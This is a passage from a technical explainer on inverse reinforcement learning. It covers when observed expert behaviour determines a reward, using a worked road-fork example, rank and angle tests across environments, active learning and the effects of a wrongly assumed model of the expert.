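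If the reward can also depend on the action, the data don't determine even that. The trivial estimator gives −0.45 for turning right, −3.22 for turning left and −1.39 for every step in either end state. An expert with this reward dislikes turning left and is indifferent between the destinations. At the original fork, this expert behaves identically to one with the reward (1, 2, 2.308). If someone swapped the two roads, the first expert would still go right on 80 per cent of trips, while the second would go left on 80 per cent.

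### What the likelihood rules out

Unlimited data rule out the degenerate rewards, unless the expert chooses at random. They also remove the freedom to penalise rejected actions arbitrarily. In the three-road example, lowering x from 2 to 0 made no difference to an optimal expert, who never took the road to x. For an expert with β = 0.5, the same change makes the road to x about 8,100 times rarer relative to the road to y, which an observer would notice after enough trips.

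Rewards that differ only by shaping give every possible record the same probability, so their likelihood ratio is 1 whether the record contains ten trips or ten million. The choice between them therefore always depends on the starting weights, the penalty term or the prior, as it did for r0 and x + y at the fork.

*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* proves that, with unlimited data, maximum likelihood has the same solutions as min-max IRL, which finds a reward under which the expert comes closest to the performance of the best possible policy. Switching between these two objectives therefore doesn't help identify a unique reward.

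### Whether this applies to MLIRL

MLIRL doesn't use soft values. It averages the Q-values in each state, and Bayesian IRL usually applies the Boltzmann policy to the optimal Q-values. The derivation adapts to both. For MLIRL it gives

R(s, a) = (1/β)[log π(a | s) + H(s)] + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) v(s′),

where H(s) is the entropy of the expert's choice in state s. For the optimal Q-values, the formula has −log maxᵦ π(b | s) in place of H(s). The function v is free in every case, so the count of n free values carries over, and so does the ambiguity from shaping. Skalse and colleagues prove that soft-optimal policies and Boltzmann policies based on optimal Q-values leave exactly the same changes undetermined.

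The rewards themselves do not carry over from one model to the other, because the extra term can vary from state to state. In the earlier example where only the left-hand end state had a second, identical action, y was 1.39 higher than x under the soft equation but equal to x under MLIRL, even though the behaviour was the same. An observer who knows the expert's policy exactly can therefore still infer the wrong set of rewards by choosing the wrong model.

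Nor does the guarantee of a single policy for each reward carry over to MLIRL, because its averaged equations can have several solutions.

### What other data would determine

Skalse and colleagues compare data sources by asking which changes to the reward would leave the data from each source unchanged. One source is at least as informative as another if every change that leaves its data unchanged also leaves the other's data unchanged. The same method shows whether a source is good enough for a given use. For example, if the reward changes that don't affect the data never alter the optimal policy, the ambiguity does not matter to someone who only wants to compute that policy.

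An observer who knew the expert's Q-values could calculate R(s, a) exactly. The expert's choices reveal only the differences between Q-values within each state, so the overall level of the Q-values, one number per state, remains unknown.

Another common source of data is a person who picks the better of two trajectories. Suppose the person follows a Boltzmann rule, choosing trajectory A over trajectory B with probability 1/(1 + exp(−β(G_A − G_B))), where G is the total discounted reward. If both trajectories are complete trips through the fork, r0 cancels and the person's answers determine 9(y − x), the same quantity that the expert's choices determine.

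Skalse and colleagues prove that comparisons of short fragments can determine the reward of every possible transition. This works because they allow the person to compare a single step with an empty fragment, whose reward is zero. If x is 2 and β is 0.5, the person prefers one step in the left-hand state to the empty fragment 73 per cent of the time, and the observer can solve for x. People may not be able to answer such a question reliably. If they compare only fragments of equal length, adding a constant to every reward leaves all their answers unchanged.

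The table lists what each source determines when all trips begin in the same state and the reward depends only on the state and action.

| Data | Changes the data cannot detect | What is known at the fork |
|---|---|---|
| Policy of an optimal expert who takes every optimal action | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal | y > x |
| Boltzmann or soft-optimal policy | Shaping | y − x |
| Error-free comparisons of whole trips | At least shaping and scaling | y > x |
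| Boltzmann comparisons of whole trips | Shaping | y − x |
| Total reward of every whole trip | Shaping with a potential of zero at the start | r0 + 9x and r0 + 9y |
| Boltzmann comparisons of fragments | None | r0, x and y |

Comparing trips that start in different states would add information. A person can say whether a trip from one town is better than a trip from another, but an expert already in one of the towns never makes that choice.

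Comparisons with errors are more informative than comparisons without them, because how often errors occur shows how far apart the trips are in value as well as their order, just as an expert's mistakes do. The order alone may not be enough to plan with when outcomes are random. For example, a coin toss between the best and worst of three trips is better than the middle one if the trips are worth 0, 1 and 10, but worse if they are worth 0, 9 and 10. Skalse and colleagues stress that the advantage of comparisons with errors depends heavily on the exact form of the errors and on having unlimited data.

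The ambiguity is worse if the reward can also depend on the next state, because an expert's choices then reveal only the average of the reward over the next states. Suppose the transition probabilities of some actions change. Skalse and colleagues show that we can choose any expected rewards for those actions in the new environment and find a reward function that produces them and still fits the original behaviour perfectly. Assuming that the reward depends only on the state and action rules out this extreme case.

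### Rewards that depend only on the state

An observer can also reduce the ambiguity by assuming more about the reward. If it depends only on the state, the theorem's formula must give the same reward for every action in a state. Comparing an action a with a reference action a₀ then gives

(1/β) log[π(a | s)/π(a₀ | s)] = γ Σ [T(s′ | s, a) − T(s′ | s, a₀)] v(s′).

Each of these equations uses the expert's choice between two actions to compare the values of the states they lead to. Cao and colleagues prove that the equations determine the reward up to a constant, unless some non-constant function v of the state has, in every state, the same expected next value under every action.

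When the outcome of every action is certain, we can check this condition by drawing a graph that links two states whenever the expert has a choice between them at some point. The behaviour determines the reward up to a constant exactly when chains of links connect all the states. At the fork, the expert chooses between the two end states, so they are linked. No action leads to s0, so it has no links and r0 remains free.

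Now suppose that the expert can either stay in an end state or return to the fork, s0. The odds of staying depend on the difference in value between that end state and s0. With β = 0.5, suppose the expert turns right at the fork with odds of 4 to 1 and stays on the left with odds of 2 to 1. The odds of staying on the right must then be 8 to 1, because the differences in value add and so the odds multiply. From these odds the observer can calculate that y is 0.88 above x and r0 is 3.95 below x. Only a constant added to all three rewards remains unknown.

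This assumption is partly testable. If the odds of staying on the right were 5 to 1, no reward that depends only on the state would fit. But odds of 8 to 1 would not confirm the assumption, because many rewards that depend on the action also fit them.

Links are not enough when outcomes are random. Cao and colleagues give the example of an agent with only one action, which might lead to any state. The agent never makes a choice, so its behaviour is uninformative. They prove that the map test still works with random outcomes if each state offers as many independent actions as it has possible next states.

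Adversarial IRL, a popular method from Fu and colleagues, relies on the same assumption. It trains a classifier to tell the expert's transitions from the learner's, and splits the classifier's score into a reward and a shaping term. Kang argues that this split recovers the true reward only if the reward depends on the state alone, outcomes are certain, the states are well enough connected and training reaches its exact equilibrium. If any of these conditions fails, shaping makes the reward ambiguous again.

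### Known features

Suppose the observer knows that the expert cares only about coastline. The fork has none, each step on the left passes one mile, and each step on the right passes three. With a weight of w per mile, the rewards are 0, w and 3w. The difference of 0.308 between y and x is then 2w, so w = 0.154 and the observer knows all three rewards.

The level of the reward is determined here mainly because the features fix the reward of a state without coast at zero. If the observer adds a constant feature, which gives every state the same unknown baseline reward, the data no longer determine the level.

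*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives a general test for such gaps. Some changes to the weights have no effect on behaviour, and the method's loss has no curvature in those directions. These directions are the same whatever the true weights are, so an observer who knows the environment and the features can work out which combinations of weights the expert's behaviour cannot determine before watching the expert.

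### Deadlines

A deadline makes it possible to separate immediate rewards from future ones. On the last step, the expert has no future to consider, so its choices show which actions it prefers for their immediate rewards. One step earlier, in the same state, it also considers where each action leads. The difference between its choices at the two steps shows how much it values the possible next states.

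Suppose the agent can wait at the fork as well as turn left or right, every state offers three actions, and the task ends after two steps with no further reward. On the last step, the expert takes all three actions equally often in every state, so actions taken in the same state must earn equal rewards. On the first step, the expert turns right four times as often as it waits. With β = 0.5, the value of being in the right-hand state on the last step must then exceed the value of being at the fork by 2 log 4 / 0.9, or 3.08. Since only one step of reward remains, y − r0 is also 3.08. Without the deadline, an expert rewarded for turning right could behave identically to one rewarded for being in the right-hand state.

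Kim and colleagues proved a result of this kind for deterministic environments, and Cao and colleagues extended it to random ones. In a deterministic environment where the agent can wait in its starting state and reach every other state from there in at most d steps, its behaviour under any deadline of at least d + 1 steps determines the reward up to a constant. The result fails in some environments. If the agent has to alternate between two groups of states, for instance, we can add c to every reward in the starting group and subtract c/γ from every reward in the other group without changing its behaviour.

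The observer also needs more data. They need the expert's action probabilities for every number of steps remaining, so they must record many separate attempts. The reward must not change over time, and the observer must know the deadline and any reward the expert receives at the end.

### The same problem in economics

Economists studied this problem before machine learning researchers did, under the name of dynamic discrete choice. A well-known example is Rust's 1987 model of when to replace bus engines. In such models, the reward for each action includes a random amount that the decision maker can see and the observer cannot. The choices therefore look random to the observer, even though the decision maker never errs and does not value randomness.

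If these hidden amounts follow a Gumbel distribution, a bell curve with a long upper tail, each action is the best one with exactly its Boltzmann probability. Kang proves that if the amounts also average zero and have a matching scale, the model has the same Q-values, policy and distribution of trajectories as the entropy-regularised one. Even unlimited observations of states and actions therefore cannot show whether an expert who turns left on two trips in ten likes variety or was avoiding roadworks on the right that the observer did not see.

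The ambiguity about rewards is the same too. Rawat and Rust trace it to several papers, including Hotz and Miller (1993) and Magnac and Thesmar (2002). Kang credits Magnac and Thesmar with proving that any two rewards that produce the same choice probabilities differ only by a potential. Cao and colleagues later proved essentially the same theorem for entropy-regularised experts.

The usual remedy in economics is to fix the reward of one action in every state, often at zero. In the model of bus engines, this anchor action is replacing the engine. Writing a₀ for the anchor in each state and setting R(s, a₀) to zero in the theorem's formula gives

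v(s) = γ Σ T(s′ | s, a₀) v(s′) − (1/β) log π(a₀ | s).

This has the form of a Bellman equation for an agent that always takes the anchor action and receives the reward −(1/β) log π(a₀ | s). The equation has only one solution, so the observer can solve it for v. Hotz and Miller's inversion recovers the differences between Q-values from the logarithms of the choice probabilities, and the remaining rewards follow. The convention fixes n numbers, as many as the data leave undetermined.

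### When the convention is harmless

Kang calls the anchor a normalisation rather than a restriction, because it doesn't limit the preferences that the model can represent. Rawat and Rust call it "far from innocuous". Both descriptions are fair. For any policy, there is a reward with a zero anchor that fits it, so no behaviour in the original environment can contradict the convention. But that reward may differ from the true one, and its predictions for other environments may then be wrong.

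For the expert who goes right on 80 per cent of trips, suppose the anchors, whose reward is set to zero, are the left turn at the fork and one of the two identical actions in each end state. The other action in each end state is equally likely, so its reward must also be zero. The end states then have the same value, and the right turn gets a reward of 2.77. If the true reward is (1, 2, 2.308), the expert actually prefers the destination on the right, but the convention assigns that preference to the turn itself.

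Suppose a toll reduces the reward for turning right by 1. Under either reward, the odds of a right turn fall from 4:1 to about 2.4:1. In general, adding fixed amounts to the rewards without changing the transition probabilities has the same effect on behaviour, and on the expert's expected reward, under every reward that fits. The convention therefore doesn't affect predictions about this kind of change.

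A proportional tax, however, leads to different predictions under the two rewards. Suppose the tax takes 10 per cent of the reward in the right-hand end state. Under the conventional reward there is nothing to tax, so the odds stay at 4 to 1. Under the true reward, y falls from 2.308 to 2.077 and the odds fall to about 1.4 to 1. Changing where the roads lead also makes the predictions differ.

The convention of setting one action's reward to zero is also safe when that reward really is zero. Rawat and Rust describe a study by Lee and colleagues of people who read fiction in instalments. A reader can always stop, which costs nothing and brings no further reward from the story, so setting the reward for stopping to zero is reasonable. A zero reward is harder to defend when the action was chosen only because the model needs one with a fixed reward.

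Every result so far also assumes that the observer knows what the expert believes about the consequences of its actions. Rawat and Rust mention a study of professional tennis players in which the reward is known instead, since a server gets 1 for winning the game and 0 for losing it. With some restrictions on the form of the players' beliefs, an observer can then infer what they believe about their chances from where they choose to serve.

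### How fast estimates converge

Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, study how quickly an observer with limited data approaches these limits. They restate the theorem for continuous states and replace the anchor with another convention, choosing v to make the average squared reward as small as possible, with each state and action weighted by how often it occurs in the long run. If there is only one state and the expert takes one of its two actions 80 per cent of the time, the rewards with β = 0.5 are 0.55 for that action and −2.22 for the other, which average zero over the expert's choices. They say that this convention picks one of the rewards that fit and does not remove the ambiguity.

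Their method estimates the policy first and then calculates the reward from it. If a model with a fixed number of parameters can represent the policy, the squared error falls roughly in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of recorded steps. If the Q-values are only assumed to be smooth functions of a state with d dimensions, the squared error falls roughly in proportion to N^(−2b/(2b + d)), where b measures the smoothness. They also prove that no method can improve on this rate in general, except by logarithmic factors. With b = 2, cutting the squared error to a tenth takes about 32 times as much data in two dimensions and about 3,200 times as much in ten. Under either assumption, the estimate converges to the reward that the convention selects, which may be far from the expert's own.

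*Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* considers rewards built from known features and proves that the squared error in their weights falls in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of trajectories. When outcomes are certain and the model is correct, no method can do better, apart from logarithmic factors. This measure of error emphasises directions in which the loss curves more sharply, so estimates can remain poor in directions that hardly affect behaviour.

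At the fork, 10,000 trips by the expert who goes right 80 per cent of the time give a standard error of about 0.006 for y − x, by the usual large-sample approximation. If y − x is 1, so that the expert goes right 98.9 per cent of the time, the same number of trips gives a standard error of about 0.021. A more consistent expert makes fewer mistakes for the observer to learn from, so the observer needs about 15 times as many trips for the same precision.

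## Evidence that narrows the set of rewards

The rewards (1, 2, 2.308) and (5, 2, 2.308) both fit an expert who turns right at the fork on 80 per cent of trips with β = 0.5. Watching more trips cannot distinguish them, because r0 does not affect the choice between the two turns. It does affect the choice if a lay-by opens at the fork, an absorbing copy of s0 where the agent collects r0 at every step. Stopping there is worth 10r0 and going right is worth r0 + 9y, so stopping is better whenever r0 is higher than y. Under the first reward, going right is worth 21.8 and stopping is worth 10. Under the second, going right is worth 25.8 and stopping is worth 50. If the first reward is the true one, a learner who inferred the second will stop and lose 11.8.

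Cao and colleagues connect this problem to the Lucas critique in economics, which holds that people change their decision rules when a policy changes their circumstances.

Observing the expert at the new fork gives the missing difference, y − r0. If all the end states offer the same number of actions, the expert's odds of going right instead of stopping are exp(4.5(y − r0)) to 1. The expert stops on about one trip in 450 under the first reward and on nearly every trip under the second, so a single trip is almost enough to choose between them. Measuring the difference precisely takes more trips. If the odds are 2 to 1, then y − r0 is 0.154. The observer already knows that y − x is 0.308, so the rewards must be (c + 0.154, c, c + 0.308) for some constant c. The value of c has no effect on behaviour as long as the task never ends.

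This calculation assumes that the reward depends only on the state. If it can also depend on the action, the expert may dislike the act of pulling over. The observer then needs to see the same actions lead to different places.

### The same reward in several environments

Suppose someone swaps the two roads at the original fork, and the expert now turns right on half of all trips instead of 80 per cent. Let b be the extra reward for the right turn itself. The choice probabilities give b + 9(y − x) = 2.77 before the swap and b − 9(y − x) = 0 after it. Solving the two equations gives b = 1.39, so the expert likes turning right, and y is 0.154 higher than x.

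Cao and colleagues prove a general version of this result for entropy-regularised experts. In one environment, each function v of the state gives a reward that fits. If the observer also sees behaviour in a second environment, with transition matrices P′ₐ, discount factor γ′ and policy π′, the same reward must fit both policies:

(v − γPₐv) − (v′ − γ′P′ₐv′) = (1/β)(log π′ₐ − log πₐ) for every action a.

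Here πₐ lists the probability of action a in each state. With n states and k actions, these are nk linear equations in 2n unknowns, the entries of v and v′. The equations always leave one combination of the unknowns free, and changing it adds a constant to the reward. If no other combination is free, at most one reward, up to a constant, fits both policies. If none fits, either the two experts do not share a reward or the model of their behaviour is wrong.

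*Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano et al., 2022) turns this into a test that a computer can run before anyone observes an expert. The test stacks the blocks [I − γPₐ, I − γ′P′ₐ], one for each action, into a matrix. The reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when this matrix has rank 2n − 1, which means that only constant shifts of the reward count as potential shaping in both environments.

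The fork and its swapped version fail the test, with a rank of 4 instead of 5. Together they separate the reward for the turn from the reward for the destination, but the agent spends exactly one step at s0 in both, so the general level of reward there remains undetermined. Adding a third environment, in which the left turn leads back to s0, determines that level too. The required rank for three environments is 3n − 1, and these three reach it with a rank of 8.

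The two experts can also differ only in patience. Suppose an expert with a discount factor of 0.5 has the same reward, including any bonus b for turning right, and goes right on 60 per cent of trips. The impatient expert's choices give b + (y − x) = 0.81, while the patient expert's still give b + 9(y − x) = 2.77, so y − x is 0.245 and b is 0.57. Rolland and colleagues show that two discount factors identify the reward up to a constant exactly when one expert would suffice for a reward known to depend only on the state. The fork does not meet that condition, because no action leads to s0.

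In larger environments, two experts are often enough. Rolland and colleagues generated 100 random pairs of environments with 18 states and 5 actions, and every pair reached the required rank of 35. In a grid with 100 states, they raised only the chance of a move going astray, from 20 to 40 per cent, and recovered the reward up to a constant. Changing only the discount factor also worked. These tests used the experts' exact policies, not samples of their behaviour.

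Small random errors in estimated transition probabilities can raise the rank of a matrix, which makes the rank test unreliable. Rolland and colleagues therefore use the estimated matrix's second smallest singular value, which measures how close the matrix is to losing another rank. If the estimate of each transition matrix is off by at most ε, the true environments pass the test whenever this value exceeds ε√(2k) times the larger discount factor. With four actions (k = 4) and a discount factor of 0.9, the threshold is about 2.5ε.

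### Predicting without identifying

Some rewards cannot be identified no matter how many experts the observer watches. For example, a driver may enjoy sunshine but cannot change the weather, so adding any amount to the reward for every sunny state leaves the driver's choices the same on every road network. Rolland and colleagues prove that the same problem arises whenever part of the state, which they call an exogenous variable, evolves independently of everything else, including the agent's actions. Exogenous variables are common in economics, where a firm may face swings in demand or productivity that it cannot influence.

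This ambiguity does no harm as long as the variable stays outside the agent's control. To act in a new environment, a learner only needs every reward that fits the old data to give the same policy there. Rolland and colleagues prove that this holds exactly when watching an expert in the new environment would not narrow the set of rewards. In terms of the matrices, adding the new environment must raise the rank by exactly n. Suppose the learner has already observed the expert in the original and swapped forks. A new environment where both turns lead to the right-hand end state meets the condition, because it raises the rank from 4 to 7. An environment where the left turn leads back to the fork raises the rank to 8 and doesn't meet it, because the learner would need to know the level of reward at s0, which can't be determined from the first two environments.

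Rolland and colleagues tested this on a grid where a random wind pushes the agent one extra step. The wind's direction is part of the state, which makes the reward unidentifiable. But after four experts acted under different wind patterns, a fifth did not narrow the set of rewards further, and the inferred reward gave the optimal policy under a new pattern. The researchers conjecture that the number of experts needed depends on how many directions the wind can take.

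They also used a model of a firm that decides how much to invest while its productivity varies at random. With 400 states, identifying the reward up to a constant requires a rank of 799, but observing two experts gave a rank of only 552. The recovered reward still predicted behaviour in a third environment where productivity shocks were much larger. When the researchers restricted the reward to a weighted sum of output, remaining capital and investment, the test for known features showed that all three weights were exactly identifiable. Knowing which few quantities matter to the firm can therefore narrow the set of rewards more than observing extra firms does.

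### Choosing what to watch

*Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) lets the learner choose the environments instead of taking them as given. It distinguishes representational unidentifiability, which is unavoidable, from experimental unidentifiability, which the right choice of environments can eliminate. In one of its settings, a small number of environments is enough. The experts are optimal, so their choices don't reveal the reward's scale. Cao and colleagues describe the result as identifying a state-only reward up to an added constant and a positive scale factor.

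The fork with a lay-by shows how a series of environments can locate a reward even though an optimal expert never errs. Suppose that x is 0 and y is 1, which fixes the shift and scale, and that r0 lies between them. The observer offers the expert a choice between the lay-by and a road that leads to the state worth 1 with probability p and to the state worth 0 otherwise. The expert stops at the lay-by if r0 is higher than p. By starting with p = 0.5 and halving the remaining interval each time, the observer can locate r0 to within 1/1,024 after ten environments. A follow-up, *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, also considers tasks chosen by an adversary and bounds the number of mistakes the learner can make before it has learned enough.

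Building new environments may be impractical, but the learner can still choose which questions to ask in the old one. Lopes, Melo and Montesano (2009), in *Active Learning for Reward Estimation in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, introduced active IRL, in which the learner asks the expert what to do in particular states. It starts with a few demonstrations and uses Bayesian IRL to draw a sample of plausible rewards. For each sampled reward, it computes the probability of every action in every state. It then divides the range from 0 to 1 into K intervals and scores each state by

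H(s) = −(1/k) Σₐ Σⱼ μₐ(j) log μₐ(j),

where μₐ(j) is the share of sampled rewards that put the probability of action a in interval j. The learner asks about the state with the highest score, adds the answer to the data and repeats.

The score measures how much the sampled rewards disagree about the expert's policy, with probabilities grouped into ten intervals. In one version of the fork, the left turn leads to a second fork with end states worth b and c. After many right turns, all the sampled rewards may give a right turn at the first fork a probability above 0.9, so that fork scores zero. If half of them give the road to b a probability above 0.9 and the other half give it one below 0.1, the second fork scores log 2, or 0.69. The learner therefore asks about the second fork, which the expert would never have reached unprompted. A state where every sampled reward predicts an even choice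 also scores zero, because the rewards agree that the expert acts randomly there.

Lopes and colleagues report that such questions generally reduced the data needed in their simulations. Because sampling from the whole posterior is slow in large problems, they propose a faster version that samples only near the best-fitting reward. This version can miss other explanations when the posterior has several peaks. In *Multi-class Generalized Binary Search for Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Melo and Lopes (2013) proposed another way of choosing questions and proved a bound on the number of samples it needs.

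Asking about states can teach the observer the expert's full policy, but nothing beyond it. Lopes and colleagues point out that some ambiguity about the reward would remain even if the observer knew the policy perfectly, whichever states it asked about. In the original fork, for instance, no question about a state would help determine r0.

### Choosing among environments

Villin and colleagues combine the two ideas by letting the learner choose, from a fixed list, the environment in which the expert acts next. A robotics laboratory, for example, can easily change an object's weight or friction, while each demonstration takes a skilled operator's time. Villin and colleagues assume an entropy-regularised expert with a known β and a reward built from known features.

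The learner first cycles through the list of environments until it has a rough estimate of the reward. Then, for each environment, it divides the information the expert's behaviour there would give about each combination of reward weights by the information the data already give about that combination. It picks the environment with the largest ratio. An environment that would only measure a well-known combination again scores low, even if the new measurement would be precise.

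After this initial phase, the worst loss in value across the list falls roughly in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of demonstrations. The bound depends on how many dimensions of the reward the list can reveal, not on how many environments it contains. For a learner that keeps cycling through the list, the researchers' bound grows with the list's length, because most of the demonstrations may come from near-duplicate environments. Their guarantee for an environment outside the list has a second term, which covers combinations of weights that no environment on the list can reveal and does not shrink with more demonstrations.

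In one experiment, Villin and colleagues gave each method 100 demonstrations from a list of ten random environments with 20 states and 5 actions, then tested the result in 1,000 new environments. They used two kinds of list. In the first, all the environments differed from one another to a similar degree, while in the second, some were near-duplicates and others were unlike the rest. The table gives the largest loss in value, multiplied by 100.

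| Method | Evenly varied list | Unevenly varied list |
|---|---|---|
| Active choice from the start | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Active choice after cycling | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Earlier method for choosing environments | 3.32 | 16.52 |
| Cycling only | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Behaviour cloning, one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |
| IRL, one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |

Active choice helped most with the uneven list. The learner did slightly better without the initial cycling, although the proof requires it. IRL from a single environment did worse than copying the expert's actions. An inferred reward works better than a copied policy in a new environment only if the data determine the parts of the reward that matter there, and the data from one environment did not.

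A second experiment used 100 mazes with three goals. Active choice needed 20 demonstrations to reach the loss that cycling reached after 100. It often picked mazes whose walls blocked every goal. An expert in such a maze wanders at random, which shows that the squares within reach are all equally rewarding. An observer who only wanted to copy successful behaviour would have discarded these demonstrations.

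### Assuming a simple reward

An observer who has only one environment and cannot get more can still narrow the possibilities by assuming something about the reward. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (Shehab, Tercan and Ozay, 2025) does this for rewards that change over time, as they may for an animal that explores, then looks for water, then goes home. The ambiguity is worse in this case because the observer can choose a separate function v for each of the T steps, which gives Tn free values instead of n.

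One of their assumptions is that the reward changes as few times as possible. The algorithm works backwards from the deadline, finding the longest final stretch that a single unchanging reward can explain, then repeats the search on the time before that stretch. Making each stretch as long as possible never forces an extra change elsewhere, because any unchanging reward that explains a stretch also explains every part of it. The researchers prove that this finds the minimum number of changes in polynomial time, so the work does not grow exponentially with the size of the problem.

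Minimizing the number of changes does not always give a unique reward. Within each stretch, the algorithm picks any constant reward that fits, and many can fit, as in the earlier example of an agent that has to alternate between two groups of states.

Relying on this assumption also requires a lot of data. In a 5 × 5 grid with 50 steps and five true changes, the algorithm found all five when given either the exact policy or 8 million trajectories. It found an average of 3.5 with 1 million trajectories and 1.1 with 200,000. It tends to find too few changes because noisy estimates of the policy leave more rewards that could have produced the data, including simpler ones.

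The other assumption is that the reward at every step is a weighted sum of the same few unknown features, with weights that change over time. The rewards for each step form the columns of a matrix. With two features, every column is a combination of the same two lists of numbers, so the matrix has rank at most 2. Finding the reward matrix with the lowest rank is hard in general, so Shehab and colleagues instead minimise the nuclear norm, the sum of the matrix's singular values. This problem is convex, and its solutions tend to have low rank.

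The researchers tested the approach on a grid with a home and a source of water, whose attractions varied over time. Each method learned a reward from the expert's exact policy in an open grid. The researchers then used that reward to plan in two altered grids, one with barriers and one with sticky squares. They scored each resulting policy by the log-likelihood it assigned to behaviour that was optimal under the true reward. In the grid with barriers, the true reward's policy scored −1.250 and the low-rank reward's policy scored −1.252. Two older IRL methods scored −1.355 and −1.324, both worse than the open-grid policy reused unchanged, which scored −1.285. In the grid with sticky squares, the low-rank reward's policy again came closest to the true reward's, scoring −1.244 against −1.222.

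These results are encouraging, but the researchers built the reward from two features, so the assumption was true in this case. The results don't show what happens when the reward is more complicated.

### How much a wrong reward can cost

The rank test assumes that policies are known exactly, which is never true with real data. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2024), in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that passing the test can therefore be almost useless. They call a reward ε-transferable to a set of environments if its optimal policy in each environment loses at most ε under the expert's true reward.

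In their example, the expert wants to be in the second of two states, which has a reward of 1. In the first environment, the agent's actions have no effect on where it goes. In the second environment, one action in the first state makes staying in that state slightly more likely, and no other action has any effect. The pair passes the rank test however small this effect is. But a reward of -1 for the second state fits the expert's behaviour perfectly in the first environment and almost perfectly in the second.

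Suppose the effect is one percentage point, β is 1 and the discount factor is 0.9. The expert chooses that action 49.8 per cent of the time, while an expert with the opposite reward would choose it 50.2 per cent of the time. An observer would need to see roughly 50,000 choices in that state to tell the two apart with reasonable confidence. In a new environment where the agent can pick its next state freely, the expert would choose the second state 71 per cent of the time, while a learner that had inferred the wrong sign for the reward would choose it 29 per cent of the time.

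Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour replace the yes-or-no test with an angle. The changes to the reward that behaviour in one environment cannot detect form a flat space, like a line or a plane. The spaces for two environments always share the direction that adds a constant. The second principal angle, θ, measures how close they come to sharing another direction, and the rank test only checks that θ is not zero. If each expert's behaviour is within ε̂ of optimal under the inferred reward, that reward is ε-transferable to every environment with the same states and actions, where

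ε = ε̂ / [ησ sin²(θ/2)].

The constants η and σ depend on the expert's entropy bonus and the environments. Each expert's data confine the reward to a band. The overlap between two bands is small if they cross at a wide angle, but if they are nearly parallel it is long and thin and contains very different rewards. Reducing the angle from 60 degrees to 6 makes the bound about 90 times larger.

With only one expert, a weaker guarantee holds for similar environments. The possible loss grows with the square of the sine of the largest principal angle between the old and new environments, and this angle is small when their transition probabilities are similar. A reward learned on one road network is therefore fairly safe to use after a minor diversion, even if the learner chose it arbitrarily from those that fit the expert's behaviour.

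The bounds are useful mainly for choosing which environments to compare, because their constants are very large. For an expert with the usual entropy bonus, two actions, a discount factor of 0.9, rewards between −1 and 1, and β = 1, two of the factors in the two-expert bound multiply to about 2 trillion. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour acknowledge that the constants are large and say that they describe the worst case. In their experiments, two experts crossed a grid, one with a north wind and one with an east wind. The researchers varied the strength of the wind and used between 1,000 and 1 million demonstrations. As the theory predicts, stronger winds gave a larger angle, a more accurate reward and smaller losses in two new environments.

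*Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, van der Laan and colleagues, 2026) considers a different cause of loss. A learner has expert demonstrations from a source environment and ordinary records of a target environment, where it has to act. The obvious modular approach infers a reward from the source and then plans with it in the target, so any error left over from fitting the source passes directly into the target's rewards.

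Their coupled approach fits both environments together. Let b₁ be the amount by which the current source values fail to satisfy their Bellman equation, and b₂ the same for the target. The coupled equations in effect solve for

b₂ + (I − Π)(I − γP)⁻¹b₁ = 0,

where P gives the source transitions under a chosen anchor policy and Π averages over that policy's actions. The second term estimates how much the source error has distorted the reward and corrects for it. A small fitting error in the source then has no first-order effect on the target values, although errors in the estimated transition probabilities still do. The proof requires the source data to cover the states and actions that matter in the target. The bound on the loss from the final policy shrinks only with the fourth root of the amount of data, so halving it takes 16 times as much.

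Hao and colleagues tested both approaches on a simulator of sepsis treatment with 128 states and 8 actions. With 2,500 source episodes and 25,000 target episodes, coupling reduced the mean squared error of the target's state values from 83.4 to 6.7. Decisions improved much less, with the loss in value falling from 0.171 to 0.168. With more random target policies, the loss fell from 0.0595 to 0.0570 and from 0.0554 to 0.0546.

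All these losses are relative to a reward that the learner chose by convention when it fixed the anchor policy's average reward in each state. Hao and colleagues state that they study what happens after this choice and do not resolve the ambiguity behind it. At the fork, the learner followed the earlier convention and attributed the expert's whole preference to the right turn. If the true reward is (1, 2, 2.308) and someone swaps the roads, the learner loses an average of 1.66 per trip because of this mistake, and neither coupling nor more data from the original fork reduces that loss.

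## When the assumed model of the expert is wrong

A likelihood depends on a model of how rewards turn into choices, and the model can be wrong. Suppose the rewards at the original fork are (1, 3, 2), so that left is the better road. A driver turns right on 95% of trips out of habit, without considering where either road leads. MLIRL with β = 0.5 estimates y − x as 0.654, although the true difference is −1. The standard error of this estimate is about 0.10 after 100 trips and 0.01 after 10,000.

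A second driver does compare the roads but wrongly believes that the left one ends in a state worth 1 per step. This driver expects to earn 9 more by going right than left, and goes right on 98.9 per cent of trips. The estimate of y − x settles at 1. A learner that acts on this estimate also goes right, and earns 19 per trip when it could earn 28.

In this failure, the data favour the wrong reward. Ordinary ambiguity leaves the posterior wide, so an observer can see that the question is open. Here, each right turn is 90 times as probable under y − x = 1 as under y − x = −1, so ten of them favour the wrong reward by a factor of more than 10¹⁹. After 10,000 trips, the true value lies about 95 standard errors from the estimate. Checking the fit would not reveal the error, because the wrong reward predicts the second driver's choices perfectly.

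A change of environment sometimes exposes the error. If someone swaps the roads, the driver with the habit still turns right on 95 trips in 100. A learner that assumes rewards depend only on the state then needs y − x to be 0.654 before the swap and −0.654 after it, which is impossible. But a learner that also allows rewards for actions can explain both records with a bonus of 5.89 for turning right. It would predict that the driver will pay a toll of up to 5.89 to keep turning right, which someone who does so absent-mindedly is unlikely to do.

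In transport research, *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (Tran, Bui and Mai, 2026) warns that a flexible reward can absorb recording errors, congestion and roads that were never available. It adds that habitual plans and information missing from the data can break the assumption that the recorded state contains everything relevant to the choice.

### Mistaken actions, information and plans

In a post on the AI Alignment Forum, Steinhardt and Evans sort errors in the assumed model of the expert by whether the observer misunderstands the expert's actions, information or long-term plans.

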